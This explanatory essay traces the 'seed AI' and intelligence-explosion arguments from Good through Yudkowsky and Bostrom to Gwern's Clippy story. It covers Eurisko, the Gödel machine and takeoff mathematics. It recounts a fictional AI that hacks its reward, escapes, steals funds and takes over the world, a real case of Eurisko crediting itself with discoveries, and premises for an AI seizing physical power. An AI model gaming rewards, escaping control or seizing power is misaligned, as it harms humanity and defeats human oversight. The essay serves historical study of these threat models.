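# The Clippy story and the idea of a "seed AI": what early AI safety writers claimed about fast self-improvement, and how it was later reread

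## What is the Clippy story, and what was a "seed AI"?

A seed AI is a hypothetical program designed to improve its own design, which would let it grow into a much more capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, coined the term in the late 1990s. Around 2001, he and others argued that such a program could go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or hours, before anyone could react. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer and researcher Gwern Branwen revived the scenario in a short story, *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, based on the machine learning of the day. Readers know it as the Clippy story, after the name its AI takes.

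### The story and the term

In the story, a researcher at MoogleBook, an invented technology company, starts an overnight training run of an experimental AI called HQU and goes out to the bars. At three in the morning, with nobody watching the logs, HQU suddenly becomes more capable and forms a concept of itself. It finds an old web page about an evil AI named Clippy, sees that the description fits its own situation, and starts acting as Clippy would, because a takeover would bring more reward than anything in its training. It breaks into a badly written website, copies itself out, steals cryptocurrency, rents computing power and infects about a billion devices. Within about a week it has trained a successor that equals or beats the best human brains at almost everything, and human civilisation ends before the month is over.

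In 2001, "seed AI" had a narrower meaning than "an AI that grows". Yudkowsky (1999) had explained the term in a message headed "Re: AI" on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. A seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it either exhausts the available hardware or becomes clever enough to build nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery). According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Seed AI* entry, which credits Yudkowsky with the term, the program can start with "minimal intelligence" but must rewrite itself without human help.

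The term was in use on the list by March 1999, when Burkhead (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, quoted Yudkowsky's "most realistic estimate" of 2020 for a seed AI's transcendence. In the November message, Yudkowsky wrote that he certainly did not worry about a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis. His emphasis had changed by June 2001, when the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit where he worked, published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length treatment of how to make such an AI benevolent. Its default scenario is a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and gains, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power over the world. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

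HQU only partly fits Yudkowsky's definition. It starts with an evolutionary search that tries huge numbers of designs and keeps the ones that score well, until one gets lucky, not with an AI reading its own source code. The AI begins the loop Yudkowsky described only after it escapes, when it deliberately researches better training methods and builds its own successor. Gwern still uses the seed image, calling the finished AI the product of "a small seed program that could be written on a few pages".

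### Three things called Clippy

Microsoft shipped the original Clippy, an animated paper clip officially named Clippit, with its Office software in 1997. It popped up with offers of help, and Sinofsky and Chen's *Clippy* (2019) gives its famous line as "It looks like you're writing a letter." Users widely disliked it, and according to Fortune (2016), Microsoft decided in 2001 to switch it off by default. It contributed only its name and catchphrase to the argument about AI.

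The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. A precursor appears in Yudkowsky's 2001 text as the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", in which someone asks an AI to solve a famous mathematical problem and it converts all the matter in the solar system into computing equipment for the job, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky recalled hearing a version of it from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research.

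It is less certain who replaced the mathematics with paperclips. The earliest surviving mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003, which refers in passing to a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, presented the earliest worked-out version at a conference that summer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he argued that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He added that if well-meaning programmers made a bad enough mistake, they could create a machine that turned first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky on other matters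 but cited no one for the paperclips. He must have written the paper some time before the conference, so we can't tell from the March message who had the idea first. Yudkowsky believes that he posted a still earlier version, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but no such post has turned up.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also came to draw different lessons from the example. In Bostrom's version, people give the AI the wrong goal. According to GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people give the AI one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks senseless to humans. The 2003 message is too brief to confirm this, and most readers learned Bostrom's version.

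On LessWrong, the discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, "Clippy" then became a nickname for any such machine. One member ran an account entirely in character as Clippy, and in *User:Clippy* gave a strict definition of a paperclip, offered a humanoid robot for hire and denied being a joke.

Gwern's character draws on both namesakes. The web page that HQU reads features an AI whose goal is paperclips, and the question HQU imagines Clippy asking is the Office assistant's catchphrase, with world domination in place of writing a letter. HQU itself wants a high reward rather than paperclips, which it has only read about. The reward is the number used to grade it in training, and HQU works out that whoever controls the computers can set that number. This is an extreme case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by a route the designers did not intend.

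### Good's argument of 1965

The reasoning behind both the seed AI and the story goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician. In a passage of a few sentences Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
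3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reprints the passage, also carries Good's remark that people seldom made the point outside science fiction, and that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

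The argument depends mostly on the step to the explosion. A machine that beats every human engineer can design better machines than humans can, but it does not follow that it can design a machine better than itself, or that each improvement makes the next one as easy. If every generation added half as much ability as the one before, the improvements would never stop, yet the total gain would never exceed twice the first step. Good showed that a feedback loop could exist and wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come, but he gave no estimate in the passage of how much each generation would gain or how long a redesign would take.

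Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, traces the idea to a report that Good wrote in 1959, and notes that Alan Turing warned in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The version in Good (1962) is closer to a seed AI than the famous one. Good proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of a baby Newton. Its makers would then teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. But he did not picture a program editing its own source code. In 1965 he guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is closer to Gwern's HQU than to the design Yudkowsky had in mind in 1999.

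Later writers largely encountered the passage through quotation. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge built on it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which popularised "singularity" as a word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky quoted the same lines at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), in which he tried to make the argument more formal.

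### Explosion, takeoff and foom

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI's improvements make it, or its successor, better at making further improvements. Self-improvement alone is a weaker and older idea. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls it a dream of computer scientists since the field began. A program that tunes itself once to run ten per cent faster has improved itself. The process becomes recursive when the faster program then finds improvements that the slower one would have missed or found later.

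An intelligence explosion, in Good's sense, is runaway growth in ability once machines can design better machines. "Intelligence" in this literature means effectiveness at reaching goals and doesn't imply humanlike thought. In a 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted Yudkowsky's formula for intelligence, which divides the power to steer the world towards one's preferences by the resources used. By that measure, an AI becomes more intelligent if it does the same work with less computing time, even if it can do nothing new.

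Takeoff is the rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability. A hard takeoff lasts hours to weeks and a soft takeoff lasts years. The early texts were less consistent about these durations. In a 2001 work, Yudkowsky gave "days or hours" for a hard takeoff in the glossary and "weeks or hours" in a table, which gave "months or years" for the slow alternative. Bostrom thought the last stretch might take "days rather than years". A rise over several months fits neither definition neatly, and people who argue about takeoff do not always classify it the same way.

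Foom is an informal name for a hard takeoff by a single system. The term comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, which they later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson doubted that one project could outrun the rest of the economy and expected useful advances to spread among many competitors. Paul Christiano, a researcher formerly at OpenAI who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), later became the best-known advocate of a slower takeoff, in which weaker AI systems transform the economy before the strongest ones arrive.

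### Four claims in one picture

These disagreements are easier to follow once the early picture comes apart into four claims:

- An AI can improve its own design.
- The growth that follows is fast.
- One system gets far ahead of all others.
- Nobody notices in time to stop it.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. An AI might improve its own design for decades with shrinking gains. Growth might be very fast in a dozen companies at once, so that none gets far ahead. One system might build a long lead over several years in full public view, or a slow rise might go unnoticed because a company keeps the system to itself. In his passage, Good argues for self-improvement and asserts the explosion, but he does not address rivals or secrecy. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" be unrivalled, because it would plan better than anyone else and could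 develop new technologies first. That inference depends heavily on how fast the growth is.

Yudkowsky's 2001 text already treated several of these questions separately. His table has separate rows for whether self-improvement needs human help, how long takeoff lasts, whether the AI has to live within the existing balance of power, and whether someone can shut the AI down if the first version goes wrong. In each row he advised designers to plan for the harder case, as a bridge engineer plans for ten times the expected traffic and assumes that most of it is fifteen-ton trucks. These assumptions were safety margins and did not have to be forecasts, but he also wrote that an extremely rapid takeoff was "actually the most likely scenario". He expected a single seed AI but advised designers to allow for the harder case of a population of many different AIs.

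None of the four claims is about the AI's goal. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to quickly surpass human intelligence, and he looked forward to it. The danger in the paperclip example comes from the goal, and the GreaterWrong entry acknowledges that the disaster could happen without an intelligence explosion. In a society that had already handed most of its work to machines, an AI of barely general ability might take over the rest by some narrow trick.

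## How was a seed AI supposed to improve itself?

The design for a seed AI went through several drafts. In *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky (1998), then eighteen, announced a half-finished manual for building one. In 2001, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* set out the theory of how minds work behind *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky (2002) gave the fullest account in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a book chapter not printed until 2007.

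Most of that chapter is about how to build a mind with some general intelligence. Only the last part is about self-improvement, and it assumes such a mind already exists. A seed AI could not bootstrap itself from an unintelligent core, because a program that can't understand its own parts can't redesign them. Retellings often leave out this condition.

### One turn of the cycle

The AI first has to observe itself. Yudkowsky imagined a program named Aisa that solves problems using heuristics, or rules of thumb. Aisa notices when it uses each heuristic and what results, and learns to predict both. It may find, for example, that giving a process more computing time produces useful ideas in some situations, and start doing so on purpose. Aisa is then managing its own thinking, though it has not yet changed its code.

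To change the code, Aisa has to connect what a piece of code does with what the piece is for. Suppose that it is slow to recall concepts, and that its programmers have given it a way to measure recall speed. One turn of the cycle might then go like this:

1. Aisa traces the delay to the routine that searches its memory.
2. It works out the routine's purpose and writes a different routine for the same job.
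3. It tries both on test cases and installs the one that does better.
4. Recall is now faster everywhere, including in the part of Aisa that writes programs. It can consider more designs in the same time, and may find an improvement to some other part that it would have missed before.

The fourth step makes the process recursive. Aisa has now helped write one of its own components, so anything that makes Aisa more capable may also let it go back and improve that component again. The effect is small while Aisa has written only a few of its parts. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all the work for a long time, while the AI worked only on small pieces that had clear measures of success.

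An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, shows how the cycle can stop. A programmer can run the compiler on its own code and get a faster compiler. But the faster version knows no more tricks than the old one, so a second pass finds nothing left to improve. Yudkowsky put such compilers at the bottom of three scales, which measure different things:

| Stage | What the AI understands about code | How its improvements build up | Who does the work |
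|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It can tidy code but leaves the algorithm alone | It applies a fixed set of routines and soon uses them up | Programmers, with the AI as a compiler |
| 2 | It can swap one algorithm for another with the same purpose | More computing power buys further gains, at exponentially rising cost | Programmers, while the AI improves a handful of parts |
| 3 | It can invent algorithms and test them against simple measures of usefulness | It always has more improvements in view, but only programmers can open up new kinds | The AI does a significant share, and programmers supply nearly all the creativity |
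| 4 | It understands how a piece of code contributes to intelligence as a whole | Some of its own changes make it smarter and bring new kinds of improvement into view | Both do the same kind of work, but the programmers are better at it or have more time |

An AI could be at stage 3 on one scale and stage 2 on another. Yudkowsky ended the scales there because AI researchers treated anything further as taboo, but he then described the next stages. In these, the AI matches its programmers, overtakes them, and reaches a point where it no longer needs them, because by the time it has made all the improvements it can see, those improvements have made it clever enough to see more. He wrote that nobody knew where that point was.

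He also argued that a seed AI would be unlike anything in nature because the thing doing the improving would itself improve. Human knowledge has grown faster and faster because each discovery helps with later ones, but the brains making the discoveries have stayed much the same. Evolution likewise produced cleverer animals without becoming a cleverer process. He therefore thought that we could not predict a seed AI's growth from the history of culture, and that it might be slower than exponential early on and faster later.

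The gap in Good's argument remains. J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and writer on nanotechnology, pointed out in 2007 that a mind that can build its equal cannot necessarily keep improving without limit. His objection applies only to the last stage, where the AI has to keep finding its own next step. Yudkowsky compared this to a ladder and asked whether each rung gives a good enough view to reach the next. Answering that requires knowing how large the gains actually are.

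### What software could do that brains cannot

Yudkowsky granted that humans held the largest advantages in 2002. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections working in parallel, and he thought its raw computing power far exceeded that of any supercomputer of the time. Evolution had also tuned it for far longer than any programming team could work on an AI. But he listed several advantages that a mind in software could have, each helping with some part of the cycle.

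A seed AI was supposed to improve itself by reading and changing its own workings. People can think about their thoughts, but they cannot inspect or rewire their own neurons. Without this access, there is no cycle of self-improvement. Yudkowsky wanted to give the AI something like a sense organ for code, so that it would perceive the structure of a program as directly as people see shapes. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who lacks even the brain area for vision. He argued that with such a sense, an AI could become a better programmer than humans while still being less intelligent overall, and so could start contributing to its own development early.

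Speed would let a seed AI do more work on each part. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip performs billions of sequential steps in the same time. An AI would have to use some of that speed to imitate the brain's parallel operation, so its deepest thinking might not be faster than ours. But it could do simple, tedious reasoning much faster and without getting bored. Compilers already outperform people at routine optimisation in this way.

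Extra hardware would make a seed AI more capable without any new ideas. By Yudkowsky's figures, the front part of the brain grew about sixfold relative to body size in the roughly five million years between the australopithecines and modern humans. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a sixfold increase takes 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result could increase its computing power even faster by raising money for a machine hundreds of times larger.

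An AI could also transfer its memories and skills directly to another AI, whereas a human teacher needs years to pass on a skill. Yudkowsky still expected a single large mind rather than many copies, because he doubted that a project would want to divide its hardware. He wrote that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

Finally, an AI could redesign several parts together, whereas evolution has great difficulty with changes that help only in combination. His example was the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter "words" specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Some spare words could stand for new amino acids, but changing a word's meaning would damage a vast number of existing proteins at once. A programmer can change a standard and update everything that relies on it in the same revision.

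A real AI would not automatically have the advantages of present-day programs. Yudkowsky warned that it is no more a computer program than a human is a cell. A mind made of fast, exact components may still think slowly and make mistakes, and the fact that chips never get bored is not evidence that a mind running on them could understand itself.

### Why the parts were to be designed by hand

The seed AI was to have many specialised parts, which people would design to work together. Yudkowsky compared intelligence to an animal's body. Legs help the animal catch prey directly, while the heart supplies the other organs, and the animal would die without it. He described five layers of intelligence, each built on those below: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

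He blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain the mind. Each project had picked a favourite principle, such as logic or parallel processing, and left out nearly everything else about human thought, but the rest did not follow from that principle. Neural networks, one of his examples, had succeeded as stand-alone tools that could learn to solve any problem whose solution could be reached in small steps with the available computing power, but he did not regard them as complete minds. Early enthusiasts had boasted that their networks shared the architecture of the human brain, but he wrote that they should have claimed, at most, the architecture of an earthworm's brain.

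He objected to evolving a design for a different reason. The changes are random, so no step uses any understanding. He thought a team building an intelligent program should use its intelligence, however weak, as soon as it exists. The main reason to have all the parts in place early, even in crude form, is that a complete but stupid mind can help improve its own parts, which one excellent part cannot do alone.

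The programmers were supposed to design the machinery that does the learning, not write down everything the AI knew. The AI would learn its concepts from experience, and Yudkowsky thought it unhealthy for people to keep adjusting them by hand. *Creating Friendly AI* makes the same distinction using the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory. Genes specify how to build the hippocampus, but not the memories it stores over a lifetime.

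Hand design suited self-improvement well, because a program can understand itself much more easily when its parts have known purposes. But nobody knew what all the parts were or how to build them. Yudkowsky described how a mind might be divided into parts and acknowledged that this was not a construction plan. Later progress came mostly from the approach he had rejected, large neural networks, which learn most of their internal organisation in training. Such a network can have full access to its own numbers and still understand little of what they do.

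### Eurisko, the nearest thing to a working example

Douglas Lenat, then a computer scientist at Stanford, had already written a program that revised its own rules. His earlier program AM, from 1976, began with about a hundred basic mathematical concepts and some 250 heuristics for combining them and judging which combinations were interesting. It reached the counting numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, then ran out of interesting results. Lenat concluded that its heuristics suited the simple concepts it had started with, and that AM could not write better ones for the new concepts.

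He developed Eurisko over the following years to supply that means. The program stored heuristics in the same format as other concepts, so one heuristic could narrow or broaden another, or change the score that determined how often the program used it. A heuristic could even operate on itself.

Eurisko's best-known success was in *Traveller*, a war game whose players design a space fleet within a fixed budget under a very long set of rules. Eurisko fought simulated battles overnight, and Lenat went through the results in the morning and threw out the bad ideas. Their fleet, a large number of slow and heavily armed ships, won a national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new design. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and the program 40.

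Eurisko also produced an early case of reward hacking. One of its new heuristics quickly rose to almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that the heuristic searched for valuable discoveries made by other heuristics and added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Yudkowsky admired Eurisko's self-modifying heuristics, though he acknowledged that critics disputed Lenat's results and that Lenat might have mildly exaggerated them. He complained that other researchers had treated Eurisko as a failed theory of intelligence when they could have reused its methods as a tool. He guessed that they never did because the source code was not open and the system was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon.

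In 1984, Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown gave a deeper reason for the stall. AM had worked largely because of Lisp, the programming language Lenat used. A few lines of Lisp can define a mathematical concept, and a small change to those lines often defines another sensible one. Heuristics took much longer to write, and a small change usually turned them into nonsense. Lenat got further by inventing a richer vocabulary that made heuristics short, but he did much of that work himself. He came to believe that programs needed an enormous amount of everyday knowledge before they could learn well, and in 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down.

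On Yudkowsky's scales, Eurisko could look for improvements but needed a human to make new kinds of improvement possible. It is good evidence that a program can usefully change its own rules. It is also evidence that the gains can stop, although one program running on computers from around 1980 cannot show that they always will.

### The Gödel machine: proof before every rewrite

A program that rewrites itself can also damage itself, and an error in the part that makes the rewrites can spread to every later version. Even if each rewrite had only a one per cent chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of the goals surviving a hundred rewrites would be about 37 per cent.

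In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky treated programmer error as nearly certain and tried to design a goal system that could recover from it. He distinguished between building an AI that makes the right decision in a particular case, one that can learn what is right, and one that wants to learn it. He considered only the last problem unique to Friendly AI. An AI that wanted to learn what is right would treat a flaw in its goals as something to fix, and would keep wanting to learn through each redesign.

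The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber took a stricter approach in 2003. His Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The Alignment Forum entry on seed AI calls it a rigorous specification for a self-improving AI that keeps its original purpose.

The machine runs two processes side by side. One is an ordinary program that gets on with the task, and it need not be very good. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the machine's hardware, its current software, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function, which assigns a value to the rewards it can expect over its remaining life. For each candidate rewrite, the searcher tries to prove this:

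*expected utility if the machine makes the rewrite now > expected utility if it carries on as it is*

The right-hand side, the value of "carrying on", includes continuing to search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later. A proof therefore shows that the new program beats the old one and that waiting would not be better. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is optimal by the standard of its axioms and utility function, so it can't get stuck by accepting a small gain that blocks a larger one. Judging each rewrite by the current utility function also protects the machine's goals, because a change that made it pursue something else would normally score badly.

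This condition is extremely hard to meet, partly because the machine can only prove things about what its axioms describe. Its designers could write exact axioms for a chip, but for a stock market or a conversation they would have to supply probabilities. If those probabilities are bad, a proof that starts from them guarantees nothing about the world.

Searching for a proof is another obstacle, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. There are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, and a proof that a large program will do better over its whole future could be far longer than 1,000 bits. Schmidhuber's search method tries simpler candidates first and gives them more computing time, which helps when a short proof exists. But nobody knows a short proof for most of the improvements that engineers would make by changing the code, running tests and keeping what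 seems to work.

Logic also limits the machine, which is named after Kurt Gödel. In 1931 he showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore have to skip some beneficial rewrites because it can never prove that they are beneficial.

Self-trust is also a problem. Before approving a new version that will keep rewriting itself by the same rules of proof, the old version would ideally verify that whatever the new one proves is true. But a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on ways around this in 2013 and found only partial ones.

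A Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change would be an improvement. This rule is precise, but almost no useful rewrite can meet it. Recent self-modifying programs named after the Gödel machine use tests instead of proofs.

### The 2001 forecast and the plan to build one

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes a 2001 forecast that, in the last stage of the project, the AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Yudkowsky's mailing-list messages from January 2001 support most of this. In them, he defended 2008 as his expected date for superhuman intelligence, gave 2020 as the end of the range, and considered 2025 "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date. He later explained that his real guess was about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it at both ends until dates outside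 the range seemed unlikely.

Yudkowsky's estimates had once been 2035 and then 2025. He wrote that the date had changed mainly because he had stopped picturing a seed AI as the joint work of the whole human race and had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He reasoned that the brain needs so many neurons working at once largely because each one is so slow, and that a fast chip could do the same steps in sequence. When another list member, Samantha Atkins, asked for evidence and peer review, Yudkowsky replied that he had a responsibility to make his best guess from the best argument he had, whether or not anyone had reviewed it.

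Atkins also asked him to show the plans. He answered that he had said he thought he knew how to build the AI, not that he had written the design down. The Singularity Institute would first obtain tax-exempt status, then work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start, then find money and "highly intelligent engineers". The forecast of 2008 therefore depended on a design that did not yet exist in usable form and a team the institute had not hired.

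The dates were partly a deadline. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the target for a seed AI and called 2005 preferable. He feared that molecular nanotechnology would arrive around the same time and that someone would use it to destroy civilisation, so he wanted a superintelligence built first. This gave him a reason to plan for early dates even if later ones were more likely. In his 2001 messages, however, he presented 2008 as the date he actually expected.

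The institute began preparing in 2001, when it sponsored Flare, a new programming language for writing the AI. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. Yudkowsky ended the 2002 chapter by saying that he intended to try to build a mind as soon as the institute found the funding. By 2005 he had moved on to a successor theory, which he thought would let a very small group build one if its members were brilliant.

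Garfinkel concluded that this technical work had little clear use for later AI development, and counted it as evidence of overconfidence. He had deliberately picked unfavourable examples, and acknowledged that he had only skimmed or not properly read some of the design papers. But 2008 and 2010 passed and the institute never built a seed AI, so the evidence of missed dates doesn't depend on how well he read those papers.

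## Why did the early writers expect the growth to be so fast?

Yudkowsky thought that almost any AI able to do useful work on itself, not just one built to his own seed AI design, would either get stuck early or quickly grow far beyond human ability. He argued for this in his 2008 debate with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, and the two debated it again in person in June 2011, according to LessWrong's page on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he called the disputed quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself.

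### Cascades, insights and cycles

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* described how steady effort can lead to sudden progress. In a cascade, one improvement leads to a different one. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing. He guessed that our ancestors' brains diverged from those of chimpanzees in a similar way. Better models of other people led to language, language led to politics, and politics rewarded cunning. He admitted that the order of events is hard to tell from fossils.

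An insight makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Yudkowsky expected researchers with insights into intelligence to get well ahead of those without them. He also expected an AI's growth to jump when it became able to do AI theory itself.

In a cycle, a step's output becomes its input in the next round. Recursive self-improvement is a cycle that also changes the mind looking for improvements.

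Growth can be slow even when output is fed back in. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the debate, describes an investor who puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest. The money grows by 4 per cent a year, so it takes more than 17 years to double. The case for a hard takeoff therefore depends on how much each round of self-improvement adds and how long it takes.

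### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's main illustration was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called *k*. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and keeps growing if *k* is above 1.

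The same arithmetic applies to an AI if one unit of improvement lets it find *k* further units, each of those lets it find *k* more, and so on. The total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is 0.9, the total levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9), which is 10. If *k* is 1.1, it grows without limit:

| Rounds, counting the first unit | Total if *k* = 0.9 | Total if *k* = 1 | Total if *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
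| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 137,796 |

A small difference in *k* has little effect at first but an enormous effect later. Fermi had calculated that his pile would reach the threshold between the 56th and 57th layers. Someone without his theory might have expected layer 57 to behave much like layer 56. His team drew out the last control rod in stages, and each time the radiation rose and then levelled off, until the final pull raised *k* to 1.0006. The radiation then doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold.

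The speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on *k*. At a *k* of 1.1, the yield of each round doubles about every seven rounds, which takes seven years if a round lasts a year and seven hours if it lasts an hour. The reaction in Fermi's pile grew slowly because it stayed above the threshold only with the help of the roughly 0.6 per cent of neutrons that came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expected an AI to be "prompt supercritical", with a *k* well above 1 and very short rounds. Toby Ord's more recent *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds rapidly shrink towards zero.

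Yudkowsky said he did not mean the reactor as an argument by analogy, and it differs from an AI in two important ways. Uranium atoms are all alike, but a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so an AI would have to keep finding new improvements. Its growth would be uneven, and *k* would be only an average. Fermi also understood uranium well enough to calculate *k* in advance, but nobody had a comparable theory of minds.

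### The premises of a hard takeoff

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky set three possibilities side by side. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Most problems get harder so quickly that each tenfold increase in effort buys only one more step of progress, and self-improvement soon peters out. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth everywhere. He defended the third possibility, an intelligence explosion, which needs four premises:

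1. An AI can make large gains by doing better computer science than the people who built it.
2. It can make most of these gains with computers that it already has or can quickly rent or steal, without waiting for new chip factories.
3. The gains keep coming until the AI is far better than humans at solving problems.
4. An AI that far ahead can turn its thinking into physical power, starting from the technology that people already have.

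If all four hold, the first AI to start the process could pass from modest ability to overwhelming power before anyone else caught up.

To support the first premise, Yudkowsky argued that human brains leave a lot of room for improvement. They evolved for making bows and outwitting neighbours, and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He also saw no reason why building minds should suddenly become harder just above the human level.

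He supported the second premise by comparing investments. An AI that can reinvest its gains should prefer a change that makes it 0.1 per cent better every hour to one that makes it 100 times better after a year, because the hourly gain compounds to more than 6,000-fold over that year. The AI would therefore rewrite its software first, buy computing time second, and build chip factories only if it ran out of other options. Extra hardware might start the explosion, because better computers make every software improvement more valuable and could push *k* above 1, as an extra layer of uranium does.

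The third premise needs the most support. Yudkowsky predicted "bottleneck or breakthrough", meaning that a self-improving AI would either stall without outside help or take off. He thought steady, moderate growth was unlikely because the difficulty of further improvements would have to rise at almost exactly the rate needed to cancel the AI's increasing ability. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, likewise judged the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff "comparatively small, although non-negligible".

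A reader of Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* found a weakness in this argument. Yudkowsky had written that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff, because it would include too many jumps and bottlenecks. The reader asked how he could then be confident that it would not be slow. The actual outcome can also fall within a range of scenarios that looks narrow. For example, the economy has grown at a moderate exponential rate for generations, even though each year's technology helps to produce the next year's. Yudkowsky again answered that the brains behind this growth have stayed the same.

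For the fourth premise, he imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build nanotechnology.

Takeoff could begin before an AI matched Good's ultraintelligent machine, since the AI might excel at programming first. Yudkowsky guessed that the starting point lay somewhere between a slightly better optimising compiler and many fast copies of John von Neumann, the mathematician he used as an example of the brightest humans. He wrote that going from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take seconds or days, but might also take months or years.

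### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom put the same problem into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If people do all the work at a constant rate and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence rises linearly.

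Once the system does most of the work itself, the effort grows along with its intelligence. Suppose that it supplies all the effort, and that a system twice as intelligent supplies twice as much. The result then depends on what happens to recalcitrance. In this table, one unit of time is how long the system would take to double its intelligence if it kept to its starting speed:

| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Time to reach 10 times the starting level | Time to reach 1,000 times the starting level |
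|---|---|---|
| halves | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| stays the same | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| doubles | 9 | 999 |
| quadruples | 49.5 | about 500,000 |

If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, halves each time intelligence doubles, intelligence becomes infinite after one unit of time. No physical system can do that, so the model must stop applying at some point. If recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. If it doubles each time intelligence doubles, growth is linear, because the rising difficulty exactly cancels the system's rising ability. If it quadruples, growth keeps slowing even though the system never stops improving itself.

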